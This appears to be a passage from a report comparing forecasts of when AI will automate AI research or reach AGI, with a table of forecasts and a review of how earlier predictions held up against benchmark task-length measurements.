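- Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which ideas to pursue, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulations that match METR's findings. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

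The first three dates don't account for AI speeding up research any further, so they could be too late. However, much of the evidence behind all four comes from Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced them more than anything else. If Anthropic's acceleration came mostly from catching up or hiring, all four dates are probably too early. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

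In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* sets a goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 30% chance that an AI would build its successor with no human involvement by 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). A company's goal is weaker evidence than a forecast, because it also serves to attract staff and investors.

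Two broader sources give later dates. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, has one question on "weakly general AI" and a more demanding one on the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record at general forecasting). It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

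| Forecaster | When | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that could automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor alone | About 60% by end of 2028 |
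| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050 |

The last two dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the expert panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Together, the panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

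The dates differ partly because the forecasters define AGI differently. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, a single occupation in which AI lags would delay the date, even if AI had long been able to replace most juniors. But the AI Futures Project's second milestone is at least as demanding, and the group gives it a 35–65% chance of being reached before 2028, so the forecasters also disagree about the pace of progress.

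None of these forecasts is about junior professionals. An AI that outperformed the best people in every office job would also meet the task standard for a junior, so forecasts of that milestone give a latest likely date for meeting the junior standard. An AI that was superhuman at AI research wouldn't necessarily be able to do a junior animator's or auditor's job, although it might soon help to build one that could.

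### How earlier forecasts turned out

The AI Futures Project's best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates coding in 2027 and then rapidly improves itself. Its authors have changed their view of it several times. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave his own forecast as around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The group's new model then predicted superintelligence in 2034.

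AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little. Then METR's report came out, and Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

A median forecast that moves three years in response to one heavily redacted report was never very firm, and another report could move it back. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is still reasonable.

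The scenario's record is also mixed. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7 times, which puts it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But AI is behind the scenario on task length. Naam notes that the scenario had AI by now completing software tasks that take people months. Two working months is about eight times GPT-6 Astra's task length of 40 hours, so even on METR's benchmark the models are three doublings, or about 11 months, behind. Naam finds that the scenario overestimated task lengths more than 100-fold for real work at OpenAI and Google.

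#### Forecasts that models overtook

Predictions of benchmark results have often been too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January 2026 forecast of the best time horizon on software tasks at the end of that year. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours because progress might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th percentile was 40.

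By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought her forecast was much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra then reached roughly the 80th percentile of her forecast with almost four months of the year left, though METR measured it on a different set of tasks. She had given too much weight to the slower pace since 2019.

The Forecasting Research Institute similarly reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel's forecast of 2050, but the results don't show how much sooner, because they may not carry over to every occupation.

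The AI Futures Project's model also underestimated the speed-up from AI. Less than three months before METR's report, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026 was less than 4% in even the model's most aggressive version. This forecast was clearly wrong only if METR's estimate is about right. METR's staff would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 times, and if AI caused 80% of that, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times.

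A forecast about models that answer immediately failed even faster. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do without chain of thought, the reasoning they normally write out before answering. It found that GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, meaning it could answer questions that take people that long with 50% reliability. Frontier models' horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019, and the paper forecast that it would reach 7 minutes by 2028. In September 2026, researchers ran 37 of the paper's benchmarks on GPT-6 Astra and estimated its horizon at 15 to 40 minutes.

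That estimate is uncertain because GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard questions to measure the limit of its ability. The basic fit gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two hours or more and assumed that the model would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. One critic replied that the model might well solve some tasks that long.

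Both fits give a horizon above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028. But among the benchmarks that still gave a usable estimate on their own, the typical horizon was only two or three minutes, no better than GPT-5.5's overall figure. That estimate is too low because it leaves out the benchmarks the model had mastered, so the old forecast was probably wrong, though by an unknown amount.

#### Where reality was slower

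Forecasts of what AI would do outside tests have a less consistent record, and several predicted faster progress than occurred. The clearest example is *AI 2027*'s forecast of task lengths, though Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* had warned of a possibly significant gap between benchmark times and real ones.

METR's trend would also have overestimated progress on OpenAI's own research tasks. On that trend, horizons would have grown almost fourfold between March and October 2026, but the agents' 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold and their 80% horizon grew by only about a quarter.
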